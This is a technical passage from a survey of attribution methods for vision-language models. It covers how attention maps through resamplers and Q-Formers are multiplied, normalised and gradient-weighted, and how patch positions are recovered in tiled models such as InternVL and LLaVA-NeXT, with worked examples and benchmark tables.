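According to Fang and colleagues, MM1, a 2024 study by McKinzie and colleagues, found that the connector's architecture has almost no effect compared with image resolution and the number of visual tokens. Fang and colleagues describe the evidence as contradictory, with MM1 on one side and Cha and colleagues on the other.

Yao and colleagues partly concede the point, limiting their claim to settings with few GPUs and little training data. Citing MM1, they accept that the connector tends to matter little when training resources are abundant. By their account, the original Qwen-VL, which has a resampler, used 1.4 billion examples for pretraining alone, while their own models were trained on about 1.2 million in total. They also expect pooling to lose more fine detail than a resampler when the compression is extreme.

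*Flamingo* reports that, in a 3B model, a Perceiver resampler scored 70.7 overall, compared with 66.6 for an MLP. Most of the lead came from captioning photographs and videos. On the two sets of questions about still images, the resampler scored 55.8 to the MLP's 54.7 and 42.1 to its 42.2. A good caption depends on the main content of a picture, which a resampler seems to keep best, and none of the five tests required the model to give a location.

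The direct comparison by Fang and colleagues, in which the MLP won in all five settings, offers some support to each side. Their detailed results show how the averages over eight benchmarks changed with the amount of training data:

| Compression | Training examples | Resampler | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 4 million | 67.3 | 70.6 |
| 4-fold | 8 million | 66.6 | 73.3 |
| 16-fold | 4 million | 67.5 | 68.2 |
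| 16-fold | 8 million | 69.4 | 70.6 |
| 16-fold | 16 million | 72.1 | 72.5 |

The summary table lists averages one to two points lower, with nearly the same gaps. At 16-fold compression, the resampler improved steadily and almost caught up with the MLP, as expected from the training-budget argument. At 4-fold compression, doubling the data helped the MLP and slightly hurt the resampler. After the doubling, the resampler scored 68.7 and the MLP 83.6 on the test of reading text in images. More training evidently doesn't close the gap in every setting, at least at these scales.

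None of the eight benchmarks requires the model to output a box, so two models could tie on them and still differ in localisation by as much as Yao and colleagues measured. A better test would be to compare matched models on RefCOCO after training each on hundreds of millions of examples. If the resampler did equally well there, its users could trust the model's own boxes more. They would still have to work out W separately for each image, because extra training does not make query token 5 correspond to a fixed patch.

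## Mapping through a resampler by multiplying attention maps

A query token has no fixed place in the image, but the connector's attention weights show how strongly it attended to each patch of a given image. The language model's attention weights show how strongly the answer attended to each query token. Multiplying the two sets of weights gives a score for every patch. This is the usual way to map attributions in models with a Q-Former or a Perceiver resampler, and it developed from a method for networks that keep a feature grid.

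### From Grad-CAM to BLIP

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a way to explain convolutional networks. For each feature channel, the method averages the gradient of the chosen output over the grid. It then sums the channels, weighted by these averages, and sets negative results to zero. For a visual question answering model, the maps had a correlation of 0.136 with human attention maps over 1,374 question-image pairs, which is weak but better than chance.

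A transformer has no single equivalent of that feature grid. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted well over 100 plausible ways to adapt Grad-CAM to one standard vision transformer. Only 26 of the 175 papers they reviewed justified their adaptation or cited earlier work that explicitly applied Grad-CAM to such models.

In cross-attention where words supply the queries and patches supply the keys and values, the attention matrix has one row per word and one column per patch. Everything the layer computes afterwards has one row per word and no patch axis, so, as Wall and colleagues point out, it cannot be laid out on the image. A resampler's outputs also lack a patch axis, so the attention matrix is the natural place to look for patches.

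BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2, has a branch for image-text matching in which words attend to patches in this way. The branch outputs a similarity score, sim, for an image and a text. Tiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-and-Play VQA*, fed it a question instead of a caption and computed the relevance of patch i as

rel(i) = (1/H) Σⱼ Σₕ max(0, ∂sim/∂Aⱼᵢ⁽ʰ⁾) Aⱼᵢ⁽ʰ⁾,

where A⁽ʰ⁾ is the attention matrix of head h, H is the number of heads and j runs over the words. The gradient filters out attention that does not raise the similarity. Their reason for including it was that many heads can be removed from such networks with little loss, so some of the attention must be uninformative.

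They took the matrices from layer 8, sampled 20 patches in proportion to their relevance and had BLIP write a caption from those patches alone. They repeated this 100 times, and a text-only language model then answered the question from the captions. It scored 62.1 on VQAv2, compared with 58.4 when the patches were random and 58.6 when every caption used all patches. *From Images to Textual Prompts* (2022) reused the same maps. *Visual Analytics for Efficient Image Exploration and User-Guided Image Captioning* (2023) found that these gradient-weighted maps were much more accurate than raw cross-attention on RefCOCO+, and that layer 7 was the best.

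These maps explain BLIP's matching score. In BLIP-2, the language model that generates the answer receives only the 32 query tokens, so no single attention matrix connects the answer to the patches. *ELIP* (2025) draws maps for BLIP-2's matching stage by averaging the cross-attention of all 32 query tokens, which weights them equally. The map therefore shows which patches the Q-Former attended to overall, but not which query tokens mattered.

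### The product of two attention maps

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Perceiving Small Visual Details in Zero-shot Visual Question Answering*, supplied the missing link for BLIP-2 by multiplying the language model's attention to the query tokens by the query tokens' attention to the patches. Their 2025 paper, *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, generalised this to other models. In the notation used so far, the formula is

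p⁽ᵐᵏ⁾ = (W⁽ᵏ⁾)ᵀ a⁽ᵐ⁾.

Here a⁽ᵐ⁾ holds the attention weights from the starting position of the answer to each visual token in layer m of the language model. W⁽ᵏ⁾ holds the weights from each query token to each patch in cross-attention layer k of the connector. Both are averages over heads. For LLaVA-1.5, W is the identity matrix, so the map is a⁽ᵐ⁾.

The formula requires choosing one language-model layer and one resampler layer. InstructBLIP has 32 language-model layers and six cross-attention layers in its Q-Former, so one question yields 192 maps. Zhang and colleagues picked a pair using a small held-out set from TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about text in photographs. Counting from zero, they used language-model layer 15 and Q-Former layer 2 for InstructBLIP, and layer 14 for LLaVA-1.5. The 2023 version avoided the choice by averaging over all layers in each component before multiplying.

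Take three query tokens and four patches, with token scores a = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and this matrix:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Token 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Token 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Patch 1 receives 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.475. The whole map is (0.475, 0.295, 0.115, 0.115), which sums to 1. For a different answer with scores (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the map becomes (0.25, 0.37, 0.19, 0.19) and the peak moves to patch 2.

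Now suppose that all three tokens attend to the patches in the same way, with weights w = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Then

p = Σᵢ aᵢw = (Σᵢ aᵢ)w = w

for any scores that sum to 1. Both answers now produce the map (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). It has a clear peak at patch 1 and looks like an explanation, but it depends only on what the connector attended to. If the scores don't sum to 1, the map gets brighter or dimmer without changing shape.

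Real query tokens are rarely this uniform, but Yao and colleagues found near-duplicates among theirs, and each duplicate moves the map closer to the collapsed case. An easy check is to keep W fixed, shuffle the token scores among the tokens and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, the original is of little use for explaining the answer.

### Dividing by a generic prompt

Some patches, including those whose tokens act as registers, attract attention regardless of the question. To remove this constant attention, Zhang and colleagues run the model a second time on the same image with the instruction "Write a general description of the image." They divide the question's attention map by the description's map, patch by patch, and call the result relative attention.

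Suppose the generic prompt in the example spreads its attention evenly over the three tokens. Its map is then (0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15), and relative attention is about (1.36, 0.84, 0.77, 0.77). Patch 2 had the second-highest raw score, well above patches 3 and 4, but it received less attention with the question than with the generic prompt.

The division also exposes a complete collapse. If all rows of W are equal and W is the same for both prompts, the two maps have the same shape and relative attention is flat. A near-collapse is easier to misread because most plotting code stretches the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1, so relative attention that ranges only from 0.98 to 1.02, for example, can look like a strong pattern. Printing the range beside the map would prevent this misreading.

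Ratios are also unstable where the generic map is close to zero. A patch that rises from 0.0001 to 0.0002 scores 2, while one that rises from 0.10 to 0.15 scores 1.5. The map's values therefore show how unusual the attention to each patch is and are no longer shares of the token scores.

Relative attention is still used on newer models. *MVI-Bench* (2025) applies it with the same generic instruction, and *InCue* (2026) includes it as a baseline on Qwen2.5-VL. But the right layer varies by model. *InCue* took the official layer for the 3B version, scaled it to layer 17 of the 7B version, and also reported a variant that searches layers 14 to 27 for the best one.

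### Weighting by gradients

The other refinement multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of s with respect to that weight, where s is the log-probability of the most likely first token of the answer. Zhang and colleagues set negative gradients to zero, because more attention there would make the model less certain of its answer. They weight both attention maps this way and then multiply the maps together.

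A short derivation shows what the gradient adds. Within one head, the output is z = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ, where αⱼ is an attention weight and vⱼ a value vector. If g is the gradient of s with respect to z, then

∂s/∂αⱼ = g·vⱼ, so αⱼ × ∂s/∂αⱼ = αⱼ(g·vⱼ).

This estimates how much token j contributed to the answer through that head. The estimate is close to zero for a typical attention sink, which has a large weight but a value vector near zero. It is also close to zero for a token whose value vector is long but points in a direction that doesn't affect the answer.

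Suppose the gradients for the three tokens in the example are 0.1, 1 and −0.5. The weighted scores are (0.06, 0.3, 0), and with W unchanged the map becomes (0.072, 0.216, 0.036, 0.036). The peak moves from patch 1 to patch 2, although the attention weights are the same.

Weighting both maps counts the answer's dependence on each query token twice, once in the gradient with respect to a weight in the connector and again in the weighted token scores. If the tokens differ only in their attention weights and the rest of the computation is linear, scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are in effect squared to 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Rescaled to sum to 1, the example map becomes (0.57, 0.22, 0.10, 0.10) instead of (0.475, 0.295, 0.115, 0.115). This exaggeration may do no harm for finding the best region, but it makes the values unreliable as shares.

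One can avoid it by applying Tiong and colleagues' formula to the Q-Former itself, with query tokens in place of words and s in place of the similarity. The formula multiplies each connector weight by its gradient and sums the results over the query tokens. The gradient then includes every route from a query token to the answer, so no separate map of the language model's attention is needed.

### Propagating relevance before multiplying

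A single layer shows only part of what happened, because tokens exchange content in every layer. Yao and colleagues therefore combine the layers on each side before multiplying. Their method, R-GAE, adapts an earlier technique for transformers with two kinds of input. For each layer it computes

Ā = mean over heads of max(0, ∇A ⊙ A),

where A is the layer's attention matrix, ∇A its gradient for the chosen output word and ⊙ multiplication entry by entry. A relevance matrix R starts as the identity, and each self-attention layer updates it by

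R ← R + ĀR.

The first term keeps what each token already had and represents the residual connection that carries a token's vector past the attention layer. The second adds what the token received from other tokens. Cross-attention layers have a similar rule. R-GAE builds one matrix from the output word to the query tokens through the language model and another from the query tokens to the patches through the connector, then multiplies them.

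Suppose query 1 places 0.9 of its cross-attention on a dog and 0.1 on the sky, while query 2 does the reverse. In a later self-attention layer, query 1 takes in content from query 2 with relevance 0.4. Query 1's row becomes (0.9, 0.1) + 0.4 × (0.1, 0.9) = (0.94, 0.46). After rescaling the row to sum to 1, the sky's share is 0.33, compared with 0.1 from cross-attention alone.

Yao and colleagues compared R-GAE with raw attention on one picture. Raw attention highlighted an unrelated patch of sky, and they traced most of the error to the language model's attention map. The two methods' query-to-patch maps looked fairly similar, as expected from a Q-Former with a single cross-attention layer. But the comparison unfairly favors R-GAE, because the raw language-model map came from the last of 32 layers, and middle layers usually locate objects better.

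The researchers also compute their maps for a correct description of the picture, which they supply, rather than for the model's own output. This makes connectors easier to compare, but someone auditing a wrong answer would have to compute the gradients for that answer.

*AnswerMap* (2026) provides better evidence for propagation. It tested the technique behind R-GAE on Qwen3-VL-4B by taking questions the model had answered correctly, greying out the highest-scoring eighth of the image and asking again. On TextVQA, the answer changed in 36.8 percent of cases with the relevance map, 18.8 percent with raw attention from the best layer and 8.2 percent with random regions. On GQA, the figures were 17.1, 3.0 and 4.5 percent.

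They also checked whether each map was high at the spot the model pointed to when asked to locate an object. On RefCOCOg, the relevance map ranked that spot above a random one 65.6 percent of the time. Raw attention did so only 38.0 percent of the time, which is worse than chance, because of sinks. On the 8B version, raw attention did better, at 63.4 percent. Qwen3-VL has no resampler, so these tests cover only the answer-to-token half of the product. The tests did not include relative attention, which might have removed some of the sinks.

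### Do the maps find the right place?

Zhang and colleagues tested relative attention on TextVQA, where the answer is usually a piece of text at a known position. They marked the answer's location by hand and kept 4,370 questions with only one relevant place in the image. For each question, they calculated an attention ratio by adding up the relative attention inside the answer's box and dividing it by the average total for all boxes of the same size. For example, if the total is 12 in the answer's box and the average is 4, the ratio is 3.

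The average ratio was clearly above 1 in most layers of BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.5. It was about as high for wrong answers as for correct ones. The paper concludes that the models locate the relevant text but often cannot make out its details.

BLIP-2's Q-Former does not receive the question, so W is the same for the question and the generic prompt. If the rows of W were also identical to one another, the ratio would have been exactly 1. The query tokens must therefore differ in what they attend to, and the language model must weight them differently for the two prompts. The same inference fails for InstructBLIP because Dai and colleagues also feed the question to the Q-Former, so a change in W alone could push the ratio above 1.

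Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found the same pattern in newer models. Deep layers of LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models gave more attention to the marked evidence than to the rest of the image, whether or not the answer was correct. So a map centred on the right object is a poor reason to trust the answer. An average above 1 also doesn't guarantee that any particular map is right, because a few strong cases can raise the average.

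### What cropping adds

A map that finds the right region should also help the model answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by cropping the image around the highest-scoring region, enlarging the crop and giving the model the crop's tokens along with those of the full image. They used language models with 7 billion parameters and did not train any of the models further.

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5, no crop | Relative attention | Gradient-weighted | InstructBLIP, no crop | Relative attention | Gradient-weighted |
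|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 47.80 | 55.17 | 56.06 | 33.48 | 45.44 | 45.71 |
| V\* | 42.41 | 62.30 | 57.07 | 35.60 | 42.41 | 37.70 |
| DocVQA | 15.97 | 19.63 | 19.84 | 9.20 | 9.95 | 10.81 |
| POPE | 85.27 | 87.25 | 87.03 | 84.89 | 86.64 | 86.99 |
| A-OKVQA | 59.01 | 60.66 | 59.94 | 60.06 | 61.28 | 61.77 |
| GQA | 60.48 | 60.97 | 60.98 | 49.41 | 49.75 | 50.33 |
| VQAv2 | 75.57 | 76.51 | 76.06 | 76.25 | 76.84 | 76.08 |

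Most of the improvement is on the first three benchmarks, which depend on small details. With relative attention, InstructBLIP gains less than LLaVA-1.5 on six of the seven benchmarks. The exception is TextVQA, where InstructBLIP gains 12.0 points and LLaVA-1.5 gains 7.4. With gradient weighting, InstructBLIP gains less on only three of the seven.

Zhang and colleagues attribute InstructBLIP's smaller gains to its training. They argue that because its developers trained only the connector, the language model never learned to use image tokens and cannot make good use of the extra ones from the crop. But when they cropped around the hand-marked answer, InstructBLIP's score on the smallest text rose from 21.79 to 69.60, while LLaVA-1.5's rose from 39.38 to 69.95. InstructBLIP would not have gained 48 points if its language model could not use the extra tokens.

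Averaged over answers of all sizes, ideal crops add about 28 points for InstructBLIP and 17 for LLaVA-1.5. The attention-based crops therefore achieve 43 to 49 percent of that gain in both models, although the two sets of questions differ slightly. On TextVQA at least, the maps from the Q-Former model were about as useful for cropping as those from the model with a regular grid.

The large gap on V\* comes from computing maps block by block and joining them, which the researchers did because the images are so large. Without that step, gradient weighting adds almost the same amount for both models, 7.3 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 6.8 for InstructBLIP. V\* also has only 191 questions, so each is worth about half a point.

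Cropping scores measure map quality only roughly. The crop is at least as wide as the model's input, which is 224 pixels for InstructBLIP and 336 for LLaVA-1.5. On a TextVQA image of average size, the smallest crop covers 6 percent of the area for InstructBLIP and 14 percent for LLaVA-1.5, so a map can miss by several patches and still produce a crop that contains the answer. Averaging the maps over all layers instead of using the selected layers changed the TextVQA scores by about one point at most.

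The score also depends on how well the model reads the enlarged crop and how much room it has to improve. LLaVA-1.5, unlike InstructBLIP, had trained on TextVQA. In the *AnswerMap* experiments, even a random crop corrected 38 percent of Qwen3-VL-4B's wrong answers on TextVQA, although it lowered the overall score from 91.6 to 89.0.

In the 2023 results for BLIP-2 with the FlanT5 language model, cropping raised the TextVQA score from 25.91 to 34.26, close to the 37.68 for crops based on the known answer position. However, Zhang and colleagues removed the half of the patches with the weakest edges before choosing the crop. Printed text has many edges, so this filter alone favours the right places on TextVQA. On a set of 109 questions about small visual details, the same method raised the score only from 33.94 to 34.77, while crops drawn by hand reached 42.29.

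### Where the chain can break

Multiplying the attention maps relies on three assumptions, each of which can fail separately: that attention weights measure importance, that one layer's cross-attention shows where a query token's content came from, and that a patch feature represents the pixels of its patch.

Attention weights leave out the value vectors, so a heavily attended sink token can contribute almost nothing to the output. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector instead. Gradients address this problem more fully, because g·vⱼ depends on the value vector's direction as well as its length.

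Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026) raise a more radical doubt in *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention*. They replaced part of the learned attention with preset values such as random noise, and on most datasets the models did about as well as before or better. Exact attention weights evidently matter less than the maps suggest. But many benchmark questions don't require precise location, and the deletion tests on Qwen3-VL show that the regions a relevance map highlights often do matter. The finding is a good reason to distrust raw weights, but a weaker reason to distrust gradients, which directly measure the effect on the answer.

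Attention from the answer's starting position also misses image content that reaches the answer through the question's tokens, which Zhang, Yadav and colleagues found to be the main route in LLaVA-1.5-13B. Weighting the same row of the attention matrix by gradients does not recover this content. Relevance propagation includes the indirect route but gives it an arbitrary weight. If every entry of Ā is 0.01, a direct route has weight 0.01 and a two-step route has weight 0.0001. Multiplying s by ten, which does not change the model, raises these weights to 0.1 and 0.01, so the indirect route counts ten times as much relative to the direct one.

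In the connector, W⁽ᵏ⁾ shows what the query tokens read in layer k, which may differ from what they contain at the end. InstructBLIP's chosen layer is the third of six cross-attention layers. Residual connections carry forward content from the first two, three more layers follow, and self-attention mixes the queries throughout. R-GAE approximately accounts for these effects, but its formula skips the feed-forward networks. Qwen-VL's connector has only one cross-attention layer, so the simple product leaves out much less.

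W⁽ᵏ⁾ also divides a token's score in the same way for every output word. Suppose a query token gives 0.7 of its attention to a dog and 0.3 to a ball, and the answer is "ball". The plain product assigns most of the score to the dog. If the answer's gradient is 0.1 for the dog's weight and 1 for the ball's, gradient weighting changes the shares to 0.07 and 0.3, so the ball gets more of the score. Dividing by a generic prompt cannot correct this, because it rescales the token's score without changing how that score is split between the dog and the ball.

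As described, these methods all stop at the encoder's output, where the patch features have already exchanged content. If a resampler gathers a summary of the whole scene from a register in an empty corner, the product of attention maps, its gradient-weighted version and R-GAE would all put the score in that corner. One remedy is to propagate relevance through the encoder too. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) does this for SigLIP-2, an encoder in which a single learned query gathers the patch features into one vector. The paper multiplies the query's gradient-weighted attention by a relevance matrix built up over the encoder's layers. The same step would extend R-GAE to the input patches, though with the same rough treatment of feed-forward networks and indirect routes. Another option is to take gradients at the pixels, which requires no propagation rules.

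## Putting tiles and thumbnails back together

The mapping methods described so far assume one patch grid per image. A tiled model has several grids, and each produces its own patch map. InternVL and LLaVA-NeXT encode a thumbnail as well as the tiles, so two visual tokens cover each spot in a tiled photograph. Drawing a single map requires placing every token correctly and then deciding how to handle overlapping views.

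### Token order in InternVL and LLaVA-NeXT

InternVL's software chooses the arrangement of tiles whose proportions come closest to the photograph's, usually with a limit of 12 tiles. It stretches the photograph to fill that arrangement and cuts it into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, each of which yields a 16 by 16 grid of tokens. The language model receives the tiles from left to right and top to bottom, with all 256 tokens of one tile before the first token of the next. The thumbnail, also 448 by 448 pixels, comes last. A photograph that needs only one tile gets no thumbnail.

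LLaVA-NeXT preserves the photograph's proportions in its tiles. Its software chooses one of a few canvas sizes, the largest being 672 by 672 pixels, scales the photograph to fit and fills the rest with black padding. Each tile measures 336 by 336 pixels and produces 576 tokens, so four tiles and a thumbnail give up to 5 × 576 = 2,880 tokens. After encoding, the software joins the tile grids into one large grid, removes the padded rows or columns and adds a learned row-end token after each row. The thumbnail's tokens come first, followed by those of the large grid, row by row across the tiles.

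The number of tokens therefore depends on the photograph's shape. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues counted an average of about 2,022 image tokens in the 13B version of LLaVA-NeXT, compared with 11 for the question. Row-end tokens don't correspond to any pixels but can still receive attention. Leaving them out of the map lowers its total, and the size of that drop is worth reporting.

### One spot in two views

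For a photograph of 1,000 by 700 pixels, InternVL's closest arrangement is three tiles across and two down, so the software stretches the photograph to 1,344 by 896 pixels, a factor of 1.344 horizontally and 1.28 vertically. The six tiles and a thumbnail produce 256 tokens each, or 1,792 in total.

Counting from 0, tile 4 is the middle tile of the bottom row, and its top left corner is at x = 448, y = 448. Token 37 of that tile is in row 2, column 5, because 37 = 2 × 16 + 5. Each token covers 28 × 28 pixels, so this one spans x from 588 to 616 and y from 504 to 532. Dividing by the two scale factors gives x from 437.5 to 458.3 and y from 393.8 to 415.6 in the original photograph.

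For a photograph of width X and height Y, with C tiles across and R down, the top left corner of token t in tile n is at

x = X · (16(n mod C) + t mod 16) / 16C,
y = Y · (16⌊n/C⌋ + ⌊t/16⌋) / 16R,

where "mod" means the remainder after division. The token is X/16C wide and Y/16R high.

The thumbnail represents the whole photograph in one 16 by 16 grid, so each of its tokens covers 62.5 by 43.75 pixels of the original. Token 151 is in row 9, column 7, and covers x from 437.5 to 500 and y from 393.8 to 437.5. That area contains exactly six tile tokens, three across and two down, and the top left one is token 37 of tile 4.

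In the full sequence of image tokens, the tile token is number 4 × 256 + 37 = 1,061, and the thumbnail token is number 6 × 256 + 151 = 1,687. In LLaVA-NeXT, the same photograph fills 48 columns and 34 rows of the large grid. The token covering almost the same spot is in row 19, column 21, so it is number 576 + 19 × 49 + 21 = 1,528. Each row counts as 49 tokens because a row-end token follows the 48 columns.

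Implementations differ, so the order is worth testing directly by pasting a small black square over a known spot, running the encoder and connector again, and checking which tokens change most. In the InternVL example, tokens 1,061 and 1,687 should change most.

### When the order or the padding is wrong

Mistakes in these steps can still produce a plausible map. If a script reads InternVL's 1,536 tile tokens as one grid with 48 columns, it places token 1,061 in row 22, column 5, instead of row 18, column 21. This puts the peak 333 pixels too far left and 88 pixels too low. In the Flash variant of InternVL3.5, a tile with 64 tokens instead of 256 also shifts the token indices of every tile after it.

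With LLaVA-NeXT, a script that doesn't account for the row-end tokens shifts each row one column further right than the row above, so the map shears diagonally. The end of each row wraps round, and the bottom row is off by 33 columns, or 688 pixels. A script that treats the padding tokens as still in the sequence places the first remaining row at the top of the padded square, which moves the whole map up by seven rows, or 146 pixels of the photograph.

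### Sum, maximum, average or separate maps

Suppose token 37 of tile 4 covers a street sign and scores 0.012. The tile token to its right covers plain wall and scores 0.001. Thumbnail token 151 covers both areas and scores 0.030.

| Rule | Sign | Wall | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles only | 0.012 | 0.001 | 12 |
| Sum, thumbnail score copied whole | 0.042 | 0.031 | 1.4 |
| Sum, thumbnail score divided by 6 | 0.017 | 0.006 | 2.8 |
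| Maximum, thumbnail score divided by 6 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 2.4 |
| Average, thumbnail score divided by 6 | 0.0085 | 0.003 | 2.8 |

Copying the thumbnail's score into all six cells counts it six times and nearly erases the difference between sign and wall. Enlarging the thumbnail's map and adding it to the tile map has the same effect. Dividing by six corrects this. If aⱼ is the score of the tile token at cell j and b is the score of the thumbnail token above it, the map is

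pⱼ = aⱼ + b/6.

Each thumbnail token then has a row in W with six entries of 1/6, and the map preserves the total score. In LLaVA-NeXT, the thumbnail's cells don't line up with those of the tiles, because the software squeezes the thumbnail into a square but keeps the tiles' proportions. Each thumbnail token's score then has to be split among the tile cells it overlaps, in proportion to the shared area.

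Averaging the two views instead of adding them halves every value but leaves the relative pattern unchanged. Taking the maximum does not preserve the total, and it makes a spot that scores high in both views look no brighter than one that scores equally high in only one.

If attention is uniform across all 1,792 tokens, the tiles hold 1,536/1,792 = 6/7 of the total score and the thumbnail holds 1/7. Copying the thumbnail's scores raises its contribution to 6/7, so the counting error increases the map's total from 1 to 12/7. The map is even with or without the error, so the error is detectable only from the total.

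The same fractions are the baseline for any claim about which view the model used. If the tiles receive 70 percent of the attention on the image, the thumbnail's 30 percent is still about twice what it would get under uniform attention, even though the raw split can make the model seem to rely mainly on the tiles. Rescaling each view to a total of 1 before averaging would hide this, because both views would count equally regardless of how much attention each received.

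Relative attention needs a different order of steps because it is a ratio, and dividing a thumbnail's ratio by six makes no sense. One should first combine the views separately for the question and for the generic prompt, then divide the question's map by the generic prompt's. Suppose the sign's tile token has attention of 0.012 for the question and 0.004 for the generic prompt, while the thumbnail token has 0.030 for both. Adding a sixth of the thumbnail's value to the tile's gives 0.017 for the question and 0.009 for the generic prompt, so relative attention is 1.9.

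Any single map loses information. On the common grid of 48 by 32 cells, W has 1,792 rows and 1,536 columns, so different sets of scores can give the same map. For example, a score of 0.006 on thumbnail token 151 alone gives the same map as 0.001 on each of the six tile tokens it covers, although the first suggests that the model used the coarse view and the second that it used the fine one. For an audit, printing the tile and thumbnail maps side by side, with each view's share of the total, is better. The summed map suits automatic cropping better, because cropping needs a single peak.

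Separate maps do not completely separate the tiles from the thumbnail, because tokens take in content from earlier tokens inside the language model. In InternVL, the thumbnail comes last, so its tokens can take in detail from the tiles, but not the reverse. A high score on an InternVL thumbnail token in a deep layer may therefore reflect fine print that was legible only in a tile. In LLaVA-NeXT, the thumbnail comes first, so the tile tokens can take in content from it.

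The choice of layer matters here too. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues removed all image tokens from the last 20 layers of the 13B LLaVA-NeXT model, and its accuracy on six sets of questions stayed the same. The model evidently did not need the tiles or the thumbnail in those layers, so a map drawn there is weak evidence of how it reached its answer.

### Objects on a seam

In the InternVL example, the seams between tiles run at x = 333 and x = 667 and at y = 350. An object spanning x = 315 to x = 370 has a third of its width in one tile and two thirds in the next. The encoder processes each tile separately, so no tile token contains information about the whole object when it enters the language model. The thumbnail shows the object in one piece, but at less than one token wide.

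The language model might identify the object by combining information from the two tiles, or it might use the thumbnail. In the second case, a map of the tiles alone would be dark at the object, and a reader could conclude that the object was irrelevant. The combined map would show it, but only as a block three tile tokens wide.

One can test whether a seam caused a dark area by moving the seam. Adding a 60-pixel margin to the left of this photograph shifts the first seam to x = 293 in the original coordinates, so that the object lies entirely in one tile. If the object then becomes bright in the tile map, the seam probably caused the dark area. The margin changes the input, so the comparison is fair only if the model gives the same answer. It also helps to draw the seams on the map as thin lines and to smooth each tile separately, because the scores on either side of a seam come from different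 encoder runs.

Encoding tiles separately also has an advantage for mapping. Before the language model, a tile token can contain information only from its own tile, an area of 333 by 350 pixels here. If we fill W with the measured influence of patches on tokens at that point, a tile token's entries for patches outside its tile are all zero. A register token in a tile can summarise that tile but not the whole photograph. If a tiled model has a resampler, each query token at least belongs to a particular tile, although it has no fixed place within it.

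However, tiling may increase the number of register tokens. An image in LLaVA-1.5 has about three. If each view in LLaVA-NeXT also has about three, four tiles and a thumbnail would have about 15 in total.

### How attribution studies handle tiling

One solution is to turn tiling off. In their experiments with the Token Activation Map, Li and colleagues fixed InternVL2.5's input at 448 by 448 pixels, so the model encoded a single tile without a thumbnail. The scores then fit on one 16 by 16 grid, which avoids all the problems above.

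The drawback of disabling tiling is that the map explains a model that sees the photograph in much less detail. A typical COCO photograph of 640 by 480 pixels has the same aspect ratio as a grid of four tiles by three. With a limit of 12 tiles, InternVL's usual software would split it into 12 tiles plus a thumbnail, producing 13 × 256 = 3,328 tokens instead of 256. Anyone who disables tiling should check that the answer stays the same, and even then the model may have reached it from different evidence.

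The setting also complicates comparisons between models. Li and colleagues let Qwen2-VL process images at their original size, which gives about 391 tokens for the same photograph. They judge Qwen2-VL-7B's maps better than InternVL2.5-8B's, but part of the difference could come from the input size.

Other studies include tiled models but leave out the geometry. Cao, Gui and Wang (2024), in *Emerging Pixel Grounding in Large Multi-Modal Models Without Grounding Supervision*, present attend-and-segment. For each generated word, this method averages the attention on the image over all layers and heads, then subtracts the average map for the whole response to remove patterns common to every word. It then gives the location of the highest value to the segmentation model SAM, which outlines the object there.

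Cao and colleagues define the map on a single grid, as in LLaVA-1.5, but also report results for LLaVA-NeXT. They do not explain how they combined its tiles and thumbnail. On a test that requires a description with a correct outline for each object, LLaVA-NeXT found 44.2 percent of the objects, compared with 42.7 percent for LLaVA-1.5. Its outlines also overlapped more with the true ones (65.6 percent compared with 59.3 percent).

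These results suggest that the LLaVA-NeXT maps were at least roughly in the right place, since SAM received only one point per object and a scrambled grid would have put most points elsewhere. In a related test with LLaVA-1.5, the point fell on the right kind of object 34.0 percent of the time, versus 10.5 percent for random points. The gain from LLaVA-1.5 to LLaVA-NeXT is not evidence that tiling improves attribution, because the two models differ in other ways.

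Kang and colleagues, who located objects with three attention heads, say that their method is less suitable for models that do not preserve spatial information. They include both InternVL2 and BLIP-2 in this group, and note that one would have to work backwards to find the token order. The two models pose very different problems, because a short calculation gives the order for InternVL2, whereas BLIP-2's query tokens do not correspond to positions in the image.

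To apply their method to a tiled model, one would have to join the tiles before selecting the heads. The method favours heads with low spatial entropy, which it calculates by grouping neighbouring cells with above-average attention into clusters. The entropy is H = −Σ P log P, where P is each cluster's share of those cells. A head that attends to a single object has one cluster and H = 0. If a seam splits the object into one third and two thirds, and the script searches each tile separately, H rises to 0.64 (using natural logarithms) and the method may reject a good head.

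F-LMM, a related method that Kang and colleagues use for comparison, passes the attention of all heads to a trained mask decoder. The decoder could in principle learn how to weigh tiles against a thumbnail, but none of the four models in their comparison splits its input into tiles, so the results don't show whether this works.

Zhang and colleagues also applied relative attention to LLaVA-NeXT, again without describing how they mapped the tile tokens. Cropping raised its score from 65.17 to 68.65 on TextVQA and from 58.11 to 61.78 on V\*. The gain on V\* amounts to seven of the 191 questions.

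### Maps computed block by block

To crop V\* images, Zhang and colleagues computed maps block by block, which resembles tiling done outside the model. The average V\* image measures 2,246 by 1,582 pixels, and they divided each image into roughly square blocks smaller than 1,024 by 1,024. They ran the model on each block with the same question and joined the resulting maps before choosing the crop.

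An average V\* image needs three blocks by two. A LLaVA-1.5 token then covers about 31 by 33 pixels of the original, compared with 94 by 66 when the model processes the whole image at once. The results, in percent of questions answered correctly, differ between the two models:

| Model and map | No crop | Map from whole image | Map from blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, relative attention | 42.41 | 47.64 | 62.30 |
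| LLaVA-1.5, gradient-weighted attention | 42.41 | 49.74 | 57.07 |
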